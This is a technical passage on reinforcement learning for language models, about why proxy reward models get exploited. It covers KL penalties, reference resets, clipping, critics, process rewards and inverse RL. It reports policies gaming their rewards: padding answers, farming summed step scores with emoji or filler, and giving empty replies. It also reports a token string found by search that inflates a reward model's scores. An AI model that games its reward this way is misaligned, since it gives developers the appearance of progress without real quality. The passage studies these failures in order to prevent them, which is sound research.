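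Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards, and $C$ is a positive number that depends on how probability is divided among the good answers and among the bad ones. $J$ is the share of good answers the checker accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. The other factors are positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether bad answers die out or take over. The clipping range $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the main term. If $\eta$ is small enough relative to $\varepsilon$, the ratios stay close to 1 and clipping is inactive.

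Rad and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 gradient steps, with clipping on and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems at the first attempt. Training with a perfect checker raised this to 20.8 per cent. Training with a checker that accepted 60 per cent of wrong programs and only 50 per cent of correct ones ($J = -0.1$) lowered it to 0.16 per cent. Clipping did not prevent this, but the experiment cannot show whether clipping slowed the collapse, because it had no unclipped run for comparison. Some of the fall may have come from answers that grew too long, which the software cut off and scored as failures.

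The theory also predicts that when $J$ is positive, errors in the checker slow learning but do not change where it ends. However, the experiments used random errors at fixed rates. A reward model's errors can be concentrated in one kind of response, as in the three-response example. At the start of that example, the good response scores 1 and the others average only 0.004, so the signal looks highly informative. By step 40, the exploit makes up over a third of those other responses, and their average score is 1.10. A checker that passes a test on the starting policy's answers can therefore become misleading later in the run.

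### A fixed reference and a moving one

A KL penalty towards a fixed reference does limit the whole run. With $\beta = 1$ and the starting policy as the reference, the optimum in the example is the policy in the 20-step row, and training stays there once it reaches it. If the system also penalises distance from the old policy, the step size affects only how quickly training reaches that optimum. The KL penalty must still be strong enough for the particular reward model, since $\beta = 1/3$ leads to the policy in the 60-step row.

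This protection is lost if developers keep replacing the reference policy with the latest policy. Some training recipes for reasoning models, including those for DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL, do this periodically. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 102 possible responses, of which one earns a reward of 1, another earns 0.8 and the rest earn nothing. The starting policy gives the best response a probability of 1/16 and the second-best 1/3. With a fixed reference and a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of about 1.28, the formula for the optimal policy gives an expected reward of 0.47. When the reference was reset every 100 gradient steps, the policy reached 0.99 after 2,911 steps under the same penalty.

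For Huang, Jiang and colleagues this is the advantage of resets. A strong penalty makes each stage of training easier, and the resets let the policy reach the best response anyway. With exact steps, they prove that the gap between the policy's expected reward and the highest possible reward is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{sK},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability of the best response. Their theory assumes that the reward is the one the designers want. Applied to a proxy reward, the same bound guarantees that the policy will reach the exploit. In the three-response example, it puts the expected proxy reward within 0.1 of the maximum after at most 1,382 steps, and the actual number is 87. PPO without a KL penalty to a fixed reference is in a similar position, because the old policy is its only anchor and every batch moves it. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two systems for training reasoning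 models, omit the fixed penalty and use clipped objectives.

The same paper gives a reason to expect ordinary policy gradients to find an exploit more slowly than the table suggests. A plain gradient step pushes on a response in proportion to its current probability. If each response in the example had its own adjustable score, or logit, the first step would raise the good response's logit 77 times as much as the exploit's. The policy could settle on the good response and leave the exploit rare for a long time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues call an extreme form of this "coverage collapse". They constructed a case in which the best response starts with a probability of at least one in six, yet becomes exponentially rare while the expected reward rises. A KL penalty to the starting policy does not prevent this.

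Coverage collapse might therefore delay reward hacking by accident, but it would suppress a rare, excellent answer just as much. It is also only a delay, since the plain gradient method still reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364 in the simulation with 102 responses. A network that learns an exploit on one prompt may also apply it to others, which the analysis of separate responses leaves out.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues also studied a version of PPO that combines reference resets with clipping. They set the clipping range just wide enough to leave the solution of each penalised step unclipped, so clipping does not change the target. Clipping helps statistically by stopping a few extreme ratios from dominating the estimate from a batch. They conclude that clipping complements KL regularisation but does not replace it, and they leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

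### Clipping as early stopping

Real runs have a finite number of updates, so smaller steps do limit the total change. If every ratio stays at or below $1 + \varepsilon$, a response that starts at probability $p_0$ cannot exceed $p_0(1+\varepsilon)^N$ after $N$ updates. In the three-response example, 60 steps with $s = 0.05$ end at a true reward of −2.33, whereas 60 steps with $s = 0.02$ end at 0.47, almost exactly at the peak. A tight clipping range could similarly protect a model if the run ends before the policy reaches the exploit.

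This works only if the clipping range determines how far the policy moves. It often doesn't, as in the RLHF runs of Ahmadian and colleagues. When clipping is inactive, the learning rate and the number of batches determine the total drift, so lowering the learning rate during training can limit that drift more directly. In the idealised run, the outcome depends on the sum of the step sizes. If $s$ fell steadily from 0.05 to zero over 60 steps, the sum would be about half as large, and the true reward would end near 0.4.

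The usual clipping ranges are also too wide to give a useful guarantee. To keep the probability of the one-in-a-thousand response below 1 per cent for 1,000 updates, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0023. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the guarantee lasts for 12 updates.

Smaller steps also don't limit the total change in the policy if developers train until the reward model's score reaches a target, because they will then train for more steps. Reaching a proxy reward of about 2 takes 60 steps with $s = 0.05$ and 150 with $s = 0.02$, and both runs end with the same policy and a true reward of −2.33.

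Stopping too early also sacrifices true reward, because small steps slow the learning of the good response as well as the exploit. Ten steps with $s = 0.05$ give a true reward of 0.39, short of the 0.47 available.

Slow training does give people more time to notice a problem. With $s = 0.05$, the true reward falls from its peak to 0.06 in 17 steps, which a team that checks its model every 50 steps would miss. With $s = 0.005$, the same fall takes about 170 steps. The extra time helps only if the team measures something other than the reward model's score, which rises throughout. With that measurement, the team can save copies of the model during training and keep the best one, whatever the clipping range.

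## Critic and reward model: which errors can be exploited

The reward model and the critic have different jobs, so the reward model does not replace the critic. The reward model's score defines what counts as a good answer. Developers train it before reinforcement learning begins and then usually freeze it. The critic predicts the score the current policy will receive, and it keeps training throughout the run because the policy keeps changing. In the egg example, the reward model gave the long answer its score of 2.2, and the critic supplied only the baseline of 1.6.

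Four set-ups are common, and only one comes close to a replacement.

| Set-up | Where the score comes from | Where the baseline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | Reward model, at the end of the answer | Critic |
| RLOO, GRPO, ReMax | Reward model, at the end of the answer | Scores of other answers to the same prompt |
| PPO-max | Reward model, at the end of the answer | Critic that starts as a copy of the reward model |
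| Process reward model | Reward model, after every reasoning step | Varies, and the step scores can take over the critic's job of judging unfinished answers |

Training can exploit an error only if the error changes which answers the policy gradient favours. Errors in the reward model's scores can do this, but errors in a baseline mostly cannot.

### Why the baseline drops out

For one prompt, the expected policy gradient is the average of $(r(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$ over the policy's answers, where $b$ is the baseline. The baseline contributes

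$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[b\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] = b \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla \pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

We can take $b$ outside the sum only if it doesn't depend on the sampled answer. It may depend on the prompt or, as Lambert notes for the token-by-token version, on the text so far. The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate.

Suppose a policy gives a good response with true reward 1 and a bad response with true reward 0, each with probability 0.5. The gradient of the sampled response's log-probability with respect to the good response's logit is 0.5 when the policy samples the good response and −0.5 when it samples the bad one. The table shows the resulting update to the good response's logit.

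| Scores (good, bad) | Baseline | Push if the good response is sampled | Push if the bad response is sampled | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 5 | −2 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| 1, 1.5 | 5 | −2 | +1.75 | −0.125 |

A baseline of 5 is far too high, but it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It adds noise, so a small batch can easily move the policy in the wrong direction. A reward model that gives the bad response a reward of 1.5 reverses the expected gradient, and no baseline can correct that.

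### When a critic's errors reach the policy

The proof covers a critic that serves only as a baseline. PPO often also uses the critic to estimate the reward still to come, which is called bootstrapping. The standard method, Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), adds up one-step prediction errors with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token. Without discounting,

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \big[r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big],$$

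where $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction for the text $s$ and is zero once the answer has ended. With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel. What remains is the reward from token $t$ onwards minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic is only a baseline.

With a smaller $\lambda$, the later predictions don't fully cancel, and they depend on the token the policy sampled, so the proof no longer applies. For a token $L$ places from the end of the answer, the reward model's score enters the advantage estimate with weight $\lambda^L$. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $L = 100$, that weight is 0.6 per cent, and the critic's predictions supply nearly all the rest. Suppose the critic overrates any text containing "Historically", and its prediction rises from 1.6 to 2.0 when that word appears. With $\lambda = 0$, the word gets an advantage of +0.4 whatever score the finished answer receives.

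Ahmadian and colleagues warn that bootstrapping "risks optimizing for biased rewards". They trained a Llama-7B model with PPO at $\lambda$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward was lower at each smaller value. The best setting was $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline. They plotted the reward used in training, so this result shows that bias slowed learning, but not whether it made the answers worse by any other standard.

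A critic's error is also less likely to last than an error in a frozen reward model, which is not updated during PPO. As the policy uses "Historically" more often, the critic trains on the scores those answers receive, so its prediction should fall.

Clipping creates another exception to the proof, because the sign of the advantage determines which clipping limit applies. In the two-response example with correct scores, a baseline of 0.5 gives the good response a positive advantage and the bad one a negative advantage. A baseline of 5 makes both negative. The choice of baseline doesn't change the expected gradient at the first step on a batch, when every ratio is 1. But suppose a few steps have raised the good response's probability from 0.5 to 0.65, so that the ratios are 1.3 and 0.7. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a baseline of 0.5, both responses are past their limits and the gradient is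 zero. With a baseline of 5, the good response has no upper limit, because its advantage is negative, and the expected gradient on its logit is −0.91, which lowers its probability. Without clipping, the gradient would be +0.23 with either baseline.

In this example, the reversal only corrects an overshoot by pulling the good response back towards 0.6, which is also where the gradient vanishes with a baseline of 0.5. The baseline changes how clipping handles a response that has overshot, but it doesn't make the bad response the favoured one.

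### Doing without a critic

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples several answers to a prompt and uses the average score of the others as each answer's baseline. ReMax uses the score of the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable token. Neither baseline depends on the sampled answer, so the proof applies directly. GRPO's group average includes the answer's own score, but Lambert shows that this only multiplies the RLOO advantage by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight).

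These methods remove the critic but use the reward model as before. Removing the critic does not necessarily harm training. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, a basic policy gradient without bootstrapping beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate, depending on the model and dataset.

The reward model's errors still affect the policy. If the reward model scores padded answers to the egg question higher than plain ones, the padded answers will be above the group's average and become more probable. Once every answer in the group has the same padding, padding no longer gives any answer an advantage, but nothing pushes the policy back towards plain answers.

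GRPO can magnify a small error in the reward because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Two answers that score 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 5. So when answers are otherwise alike, a slight bias towards padding has as much influence as a large difference in quality would.

### A critic that starts as the reward model

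PPO-max, a version of PPO for chat models, copies the reward model's weights into the critic before training. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, note that this starting point is imperfect because the reward model scores whole answers, while the critic has to score every partial one. They also tried starting the critic from the supervised fine-tuned model with a new output layer, and both versions converged to similar results. Training the critic alone before updating the policy made the run more stable.

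Initializing the critic from the reward model therefore seems to matter little in the long run, as expected, since the critic serves mainly as a baseline. It could matter more early in training if $\lambda$ is below 1, because the critic starts with the reward model's errors and its predictions enter the advantages.

Zheng and colleagues also give examples of errors in the reward model itself. In one, the prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. One answer wrongly called it a porridge, and another asked for more information. The reward model scored the porridge answer higher, although the human label favoured the request for more information. In their ordinary PPO runs, the policy fell into fixed patterns that received unusually high scores, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged its behaviour better. A perfect critic would not have helped, because it would have predicted those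 inflated scores correctly.

### When the reward model scores partial answers

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it. It comes closest to replacing the critic, since both networks evaluate unfinished text. But the advantage uses differences between the critic's predictions, whereas a process reward model's scores are usually added together.

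Adding up the step scores makes it easy for the policy to raise its reward with filler. Suppose one useful step scores 0.9 and a filler step such as "Step done" scores 0.2. An answer with only the useful step gets 0.9, while the same answer with ten filler steps gets 2.9. If every step has a positive score, the policy can always increase the total by writing another step.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. It takes a function $\Phi$ that scores a partial answer and pays the policy only for changes in it:

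$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When these payments are added up over an answer of $T$ steps, each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero for a finished answer, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. Every answer to a given prompt gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

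If the prompt in the filler example has a potential of 0.5 and there is no discounting, the short answer earns +0.4 for its useful step and −0.9 when it ends, for a total of −0.5. The padded answer earns +0.4 for the useful step, −0.7 for the first filler step, nothing for the next nine and −0.2 at the end, which is also −0.5 in total. The potential must be zero at the end. Otherwise, the policy could not collect more reward just by adding steps, but it could still gain by finishing on text that the reward model overrates.

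A critic with $\lambda = 1$ fits the same pattern, with $V$ as the potential. A network that overrates filler therefore doesn't change the expected gradient when used as a critic in this way, but it can ruin training when its scores are added up as rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines reward shaping as a change that speeds up learning or steers behaviour without substantially changing the best policy, a definition that summed step scores don't meet.

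### Process rewards in training

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested summed step scores with PPO. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer and up to 1 for each step. To label the steps that trained the process reward model, they had a language model continue each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. This method tests whether the problem is still solvable after a step, so a harmless filler step can easily count as correct even though it doesn't help.

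The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the model always picks the most probable token.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Correct answer + score for the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Correct answer + summed step scores, after one epoch | 11.16 |
| Correct answer + normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.36 |
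| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30 |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68 |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

When the step scores were summed, answers became longer and had many more steps. In one example, the policy began a solution sensibly, then added steps that were single words or an emoji. The reward model gave the emoji 0.20 and the step "nothing" 0.13, and the whole answer earned 146.42. The 5-point reward for a correct answer could not prevent this, because 42 empty steps at 0.12 each add up to more than 5 points.

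Clip here is a form of reward clipping that subtracts a threshold from every step score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can never add to the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, which makes the intermediate scores cancel. It resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order, and the return from each step before the last still includes that step's own score. The reward model can therefore still influence which step the policy favours, but by at most 1 point, compared with 5 for a correct answer. Both methods prevented the collapse. The best combination beat the correct-answer reward by less than one percentage point, so these results are better evidence that the methods stop reward farming than that process rewards are useful.

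*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also attributes reward hacking to summing the scores of individual reasoning steps. Its process reward model, trained on human labels for each step, gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and negative scores to mistakes in the solution. Adding the scores taught the policy to keep discussing the problem without solving it. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training.

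Their alternative values an answer by its worst step, so good steps cannot make up for a bad one and extra steps cannot raise the total. Training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3. But at step 270 the policy began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday." The reward model scored these replies highly because it processes text from left to right and could not detect that no solution would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this hacking in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. Adding known correct answers for a tenth of the problems reduced it and raised the best average to 53.3.

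They also found a baseline that breaks the rule in the proof. It subtracted the other answers' average step reward once for each step in an answer, so the total subtracted depended on that answer's own length. If the average is 0.1 per step and two answers each have a total reward of 0.8, an answer with four steps is left with 0.4 and an answer with one step is left with 0.7. The policy learned to put everything into a single very long step.

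More recent results suggest that removing the sum is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score. They tested two reward models, one that used the score of the last step and one that used the lowest step score, so neither used a sum. The policies still reached rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4 per cent of the problems. The last-step score encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, while the lowest-step score encouraged very short answers that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing, much like the empty replies that Cheng and colleagues saw.

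The reward became almost perfect without a matching gain in accuracy. This is stronger evidence of hacking than low accuracy alone, since AIME problems are hard for such a small model. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43 per cent of the increase in reward to style. They also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of faulty solutions, and a string of 100 tokens raised one small reward model's average from 0.237 to 0.954. The search failed against the model that used the lowest step score, but reinforcement learning exploited that model too, so resistance to the search didn't reliably indicate safety during training.

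The same problem can arise when the model being trained is a reward model. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that writes critiques earned a process reward for matching human critiques. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

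### What clipping does with a wrong advantage

In the two-response example, suppose the reward model scores the good response 1 and the bad one 1.5, and the baseline is their average, 1.25. The good response has an advantage of −0.25 and the bad one +0.25. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the gradient once the probability of the bad response has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. By then, the expected score has risen from 1.25 to 1.30, and the expected true reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. Clipping limits the size of the step but doesn't correct its direction when the reward model is wrong.

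Clipping is more useful against errors that vary from batch to batch. A noisy critic or an unlucky sample may push the policy the wrong way once, but the next batch will probably have different errors, which can partly cancel the first. Until then, clipping keeps the damage small, which fits the finding of Huang, Jiang and colleagues that it limits the statistical harm from extreme ratios. A frozen reward model that scores padding too highly will repeat that error in the next batch, when clipping limits changes relative to a policy that already pads more.

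The process-reward experiments also show that hacking can develop when clipping can have little or no effect. Cheng and colleagues took one gradient step per batch, so clipping should have had no effect. In one of their runs that combined process rewards with an answer checker, the checker began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five gradient steps. Gao and colleagues split each batch into four parts, so clipping could take effect, but accuracy still collapsed when they summed the step scores. They varied the reward and the batch size but not the clipping range, so we can't tell from their results whether tighter clipping would have delayed the collapse.

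## Reward models learned from human demonstrations

The answers people write for supervised fine-tuning come with no scores or rejected alternatives, but inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can still infer a reward from them by searching for one that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The reward IRL infers depends on what the method assumes about the answers the demonstrators did not write.

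### Maximum-entropy inference

The standard method, maximum-entropy IRL, goes back to Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. It assumes that demonstrators usually choose behaviour with a high reward but sometimes choose something else. For a model that answers prompts, the assumption is

$$p_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}.$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient is a difference between two averages:

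$$\nabla \log p_r = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}[\nabla r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_r}[\nabla r(x,y)].$$

Training raises the reward of what the demonstrators wrote and lowers the reward of what the current reward predicts they would write. Suppose 20 per cent of the human answers about boiling eggs include some history, but the current reward predicts only 5 per cent. If $r$ contains a weight for history, the gradient on that weight is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, so the weight rises until the two percentages match, whether or not readers wanted the history.

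The name comes from another way to state the problem. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method is equivalent to finding the most random policy whose average features match the demonstrations, as the tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

The denominator is a sum over every possible answer, which has too many terms to compute. Later methods avoid computing it by training a classifier on samples.

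### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), trained one network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and trained the policy to fool it. Let $D$ be the probability the classifier gives that a sample came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round.) The classifier maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - D)],$$

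and the policy receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which is high when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. On simulated robots, a sample is a state and an action. For a chat model it can be a prompt and a whole answer.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL), which instead uses the log-odds $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward. For a perfect classifier, this is the logarithm of the demonstrator's frequency of a behavior divided by the policy's. The next table applies both formulas to three kinds of answer to the egg question, with invented frequencies.

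| Answer | Demonstrators | Policy | $D$ | GAIL reward | Log-odds reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Medium | 50% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Essay with history | 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The reward measures how often the demonstrators give an answer relative to how often the policy does. This ratio is highest for the essay, so the essay gets the highest reward even though it is the demonstrators' least common answer. Because the reward depends on the policy's own behavior, it is only meaningful for the policy the classifier was trained against. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, a perfect classifier outputs 0.5 for everything and all answers earn the same reward. Fu and colleagues therefore call GAIL's classifier unsuitable as a reward to keep after training.

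AIRL builds a lasting reward into the classifier by giving it the form

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The log-odds are then $f - \log \pi$, where $f$ is the learned reward and $-\log \pi$ is a bonus for staying random. At the optimum, $f$ equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities. It remains informative after the policy matches the demonstrator, because the policy's probabilities are in a separate term.

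In tests on nine control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while imitation by supervised learning never exceeded 60 per cent of that performance. The "experts" in both the GAIL and AIRL papers were policies trained on the true reward, not people, so their demonstrations were more consistent than human answers would be.

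### Versions for language models

Supervised fine-tuning is already a form of direct imitation. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, asked whether learning a reward from the same demonstrations works better. They look for the reward whose KL-penalised optimum, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, makes the human answers most probable, and prove that this is equivalent to

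$$\max_r \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ is a demonstration and $\tilde y$ is an answer from the current policy. Their algorithm alternates between the two sides. It samples new answers, raises the reward of the demonstrations relative to those answers, and then moves the policy towards the optimum for the new reward.

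In a small example, the reference policy gives three possible answers equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third answer. Supervised fine-tuning raises the third answer's probability to 1. If the learned reward must lie between 0 and $R$, the IRL solution raises it to $e^{R/\beta}/(2 + e^{R/\beta})$. With $R/\beta = 2$, that is 0.79, and the other two answers keep about 0.11 each because the reward limit and the KL penalty keep the policy closer to the reference policy.

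Li, Li and colleagues also trained only on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons, treating them as demonstrations. On test prompts, ordinary fine-tuning gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones. Both of their IRL methods gave the preferred answers a higher probability, even though they were not trained on any rejected answers. The score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a general benchmark, rose only slightly, from 59.47 to 61.03 per cent.

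Zeng and colleagues describe the same approach using the Bradley–Terry model from preference training, with the human answer treated as the winner of every pair. Training on the plain difference between the two scores could widen the gap without limit. They list PPO among the methods for maximising such a learned reward with a KL penalty, so a demonstration-based system can include clipping.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, avoid the alternation, which they describe as unstable and computationally demanding for large models. They train the classifier once, on fixed sets of answers, and use its logit (the output before the final sigmoid) as a fixed reward. This is the log-odds reward from the table.

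*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that have already been through RLHF, treating such a model as the demonstrator and its earlier version as the baseline. The reward model learns to pick out the trained model's answer from among several baseline answers. The reconstructed reward correlated at 0.89 or higher with the reward used in the original training. Policies trained on it were nearly indistinguishable from the original RLHF model, with win rates within 2 percentage points of 50 per cent.

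*IR³* is designed to find reward hacking after it has happened, and the training includes no human demonstrations. Some of the models that Beigi and colleagues studied had learned to write long answers or to refuse harmless requests, and the reconstructed reward contained features for these habits. This implies that rewards learned from demonstrations will, in general, tend to favor the demonstrator's bad habits.

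### What demonstrations leave out

In a comparison dataset, a person has judged each rejected answer to be worse than a specific alternative. Demonstrations contain no such judgements, so the algorithm has to supply the bad examples itself, usually by treating everything the model writes as worse than everything the humans wrote. Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable if the demonstrations are of high quality, but it can still penalise good answers. In the table above, the short answer gets −0.69 only because the model writes it more often than the demonstrators do, although 30 per cent of them wrote it and nobody judged it to be bad.

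The two kinds of data also make different mistakes likely. The answers in a comparison usually come from the same model, so they tend to share a style, and the judgement has a fair chance of reflecting quality. (The human preference for length shows that it doesn't always.) A demonstration and a model's answer come from different writers. A classifier can separate them by punctuation, favourite verbs or formatting without learning anything about quality. Sun and van der Schaar call this difference heterogeneity and warn that it can lead to reward hacking. They compared three ways to choose the classifier's examples with an ordinary preference-trained model:

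| Reward model | Negative examples | Positive examples | Difference in writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init–Demo | Answers from the initial model | Demonstrations | High |
| SFT–Demo | Answers from the fine-tuned model | Demonstrations | Higher still |
| Init–SFT | Answers from the initial model | Answers from the fine-tuned model | Low |
| Preference-trained | Rejected answers | Preferred answers | None |

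SFT–Demo should be the most vulnerable to hacking because fine-tuning has already closed much of the gap in quality, so style makes up more of the remaining difference that the classifier can detect. Init–SFT leaves the demonstrations out of the classifier's training set. The fine-tuned model has learned from them but shares most of its style with the initial model, so the difference between the two should reflect what the demonstrations taught.

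The experiments used GPT-2 on a harmlessness task and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a helpfulness task. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for the first task and 42,700 for the second. Each reward model picked the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model, and separate "gold" reward models graded the choices. Init–SFT had the highest win rates and scores of the reward models learned from demonstrations, and by this measure it matched or beat the one trained on preferences.

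GPT-4 also compared the answers chosen by Init–SFT with those chosen by the preference-trained model and with ordinary fine-tuned answers:

| Task | Init–SFT against | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Preference-trained model | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Harmlessness | Fine-tuned model alone | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Helpfulness | Preference-trained model | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
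| Helpfulness | Fine-tuned model alone | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |

The demonstration-based reward clearly won on harmlessness and narrowly lost on helpfulness. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so some of the wins may come from resembling GPT-4's style. The preference-trained model learned from human choices and didn't have this advantage. Choosing the best of several answers also applies less optimization pressure to a reward model than reinforcement learning does, because the policy never changes and the choice is limited to answers the fine-tuned model already gives.

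Many rewards can also explain the same demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL determines which policy follows from a given reward, but Fu and colleagues point out that it doesn't determine which reward produced a given policy. If every demonstrator's answer is both accurate and long, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the data equally well. The two rewards differ only on short accurate answers and long wrong ones, which the demonstrations don't contain. Comparing a short correct answer with a long wrong one would help to distinguish them. Beigi and colleagues accept the ambiguity because they need a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training. The choice of reward matters more when a system goes on to maximise it.

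Finally, the training data don't determine the scores of answers that neither the demonstrators nor the policy has given. If nobody has answered the egg question with a page of repeated emoji, the score of such a page depends on how the network extrapolates. Preference-trained models have the same weakness, but with demonstrations a developer can fix it without asking people for more labels. Once the policy starts writing pages of emoji, the developer can add them to the next training set as negative examples.

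### When a learned reward transfers

IRL researchers have long hoped that a learned reward would transfer better than an imitated policy. A robot that has inferred the goal could reach it in a new environment where copying the demonstrated movements would fail. Fu and colleagues claim that AIRL can learn rewards that transfer, and they state the conditions precisely.

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from demonstrations whether the inferred reward contains a shaping term. That term can do harm if the environment changes. In a maze where turning left leads to the goal, a reward for turning left explains the demonstrations just as well as a reward for reaching the goal. If the left passage is later blocked, only training on the reward for reaching the goal still produces an agent that gets there.

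AIRL therefore splits the learned function in two:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The function $h$ absorbs the shaping, and $g$, which depends only on the state, is the reward to keep. Fu and colleagues prove that, if three conditions hold, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant and so leads to the best policy under any dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state).

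- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the state, and produces the optimal policy in the training environment.
- The training environment is "decomposable". Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect every state to every other.

They also prove a converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

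In the experiments, the learned reward was used to train a new policy in a changed environment. One test moved the opening in a maze from the left to the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently, because the other learned rewards led the agent back to the blocked path. Another test disabled and shrank two legs of a four-legged robot. The results for the robot, averaged over five runs, were:

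| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL (an earlier adversarial method), state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy copied without retraining | −58.8 |

AIRL's robot learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, but it earned only about 41 per cent of the score reached by training on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower the score when the robot and its environment stay the same. On Half-Cheetah, a running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward on states and actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward.

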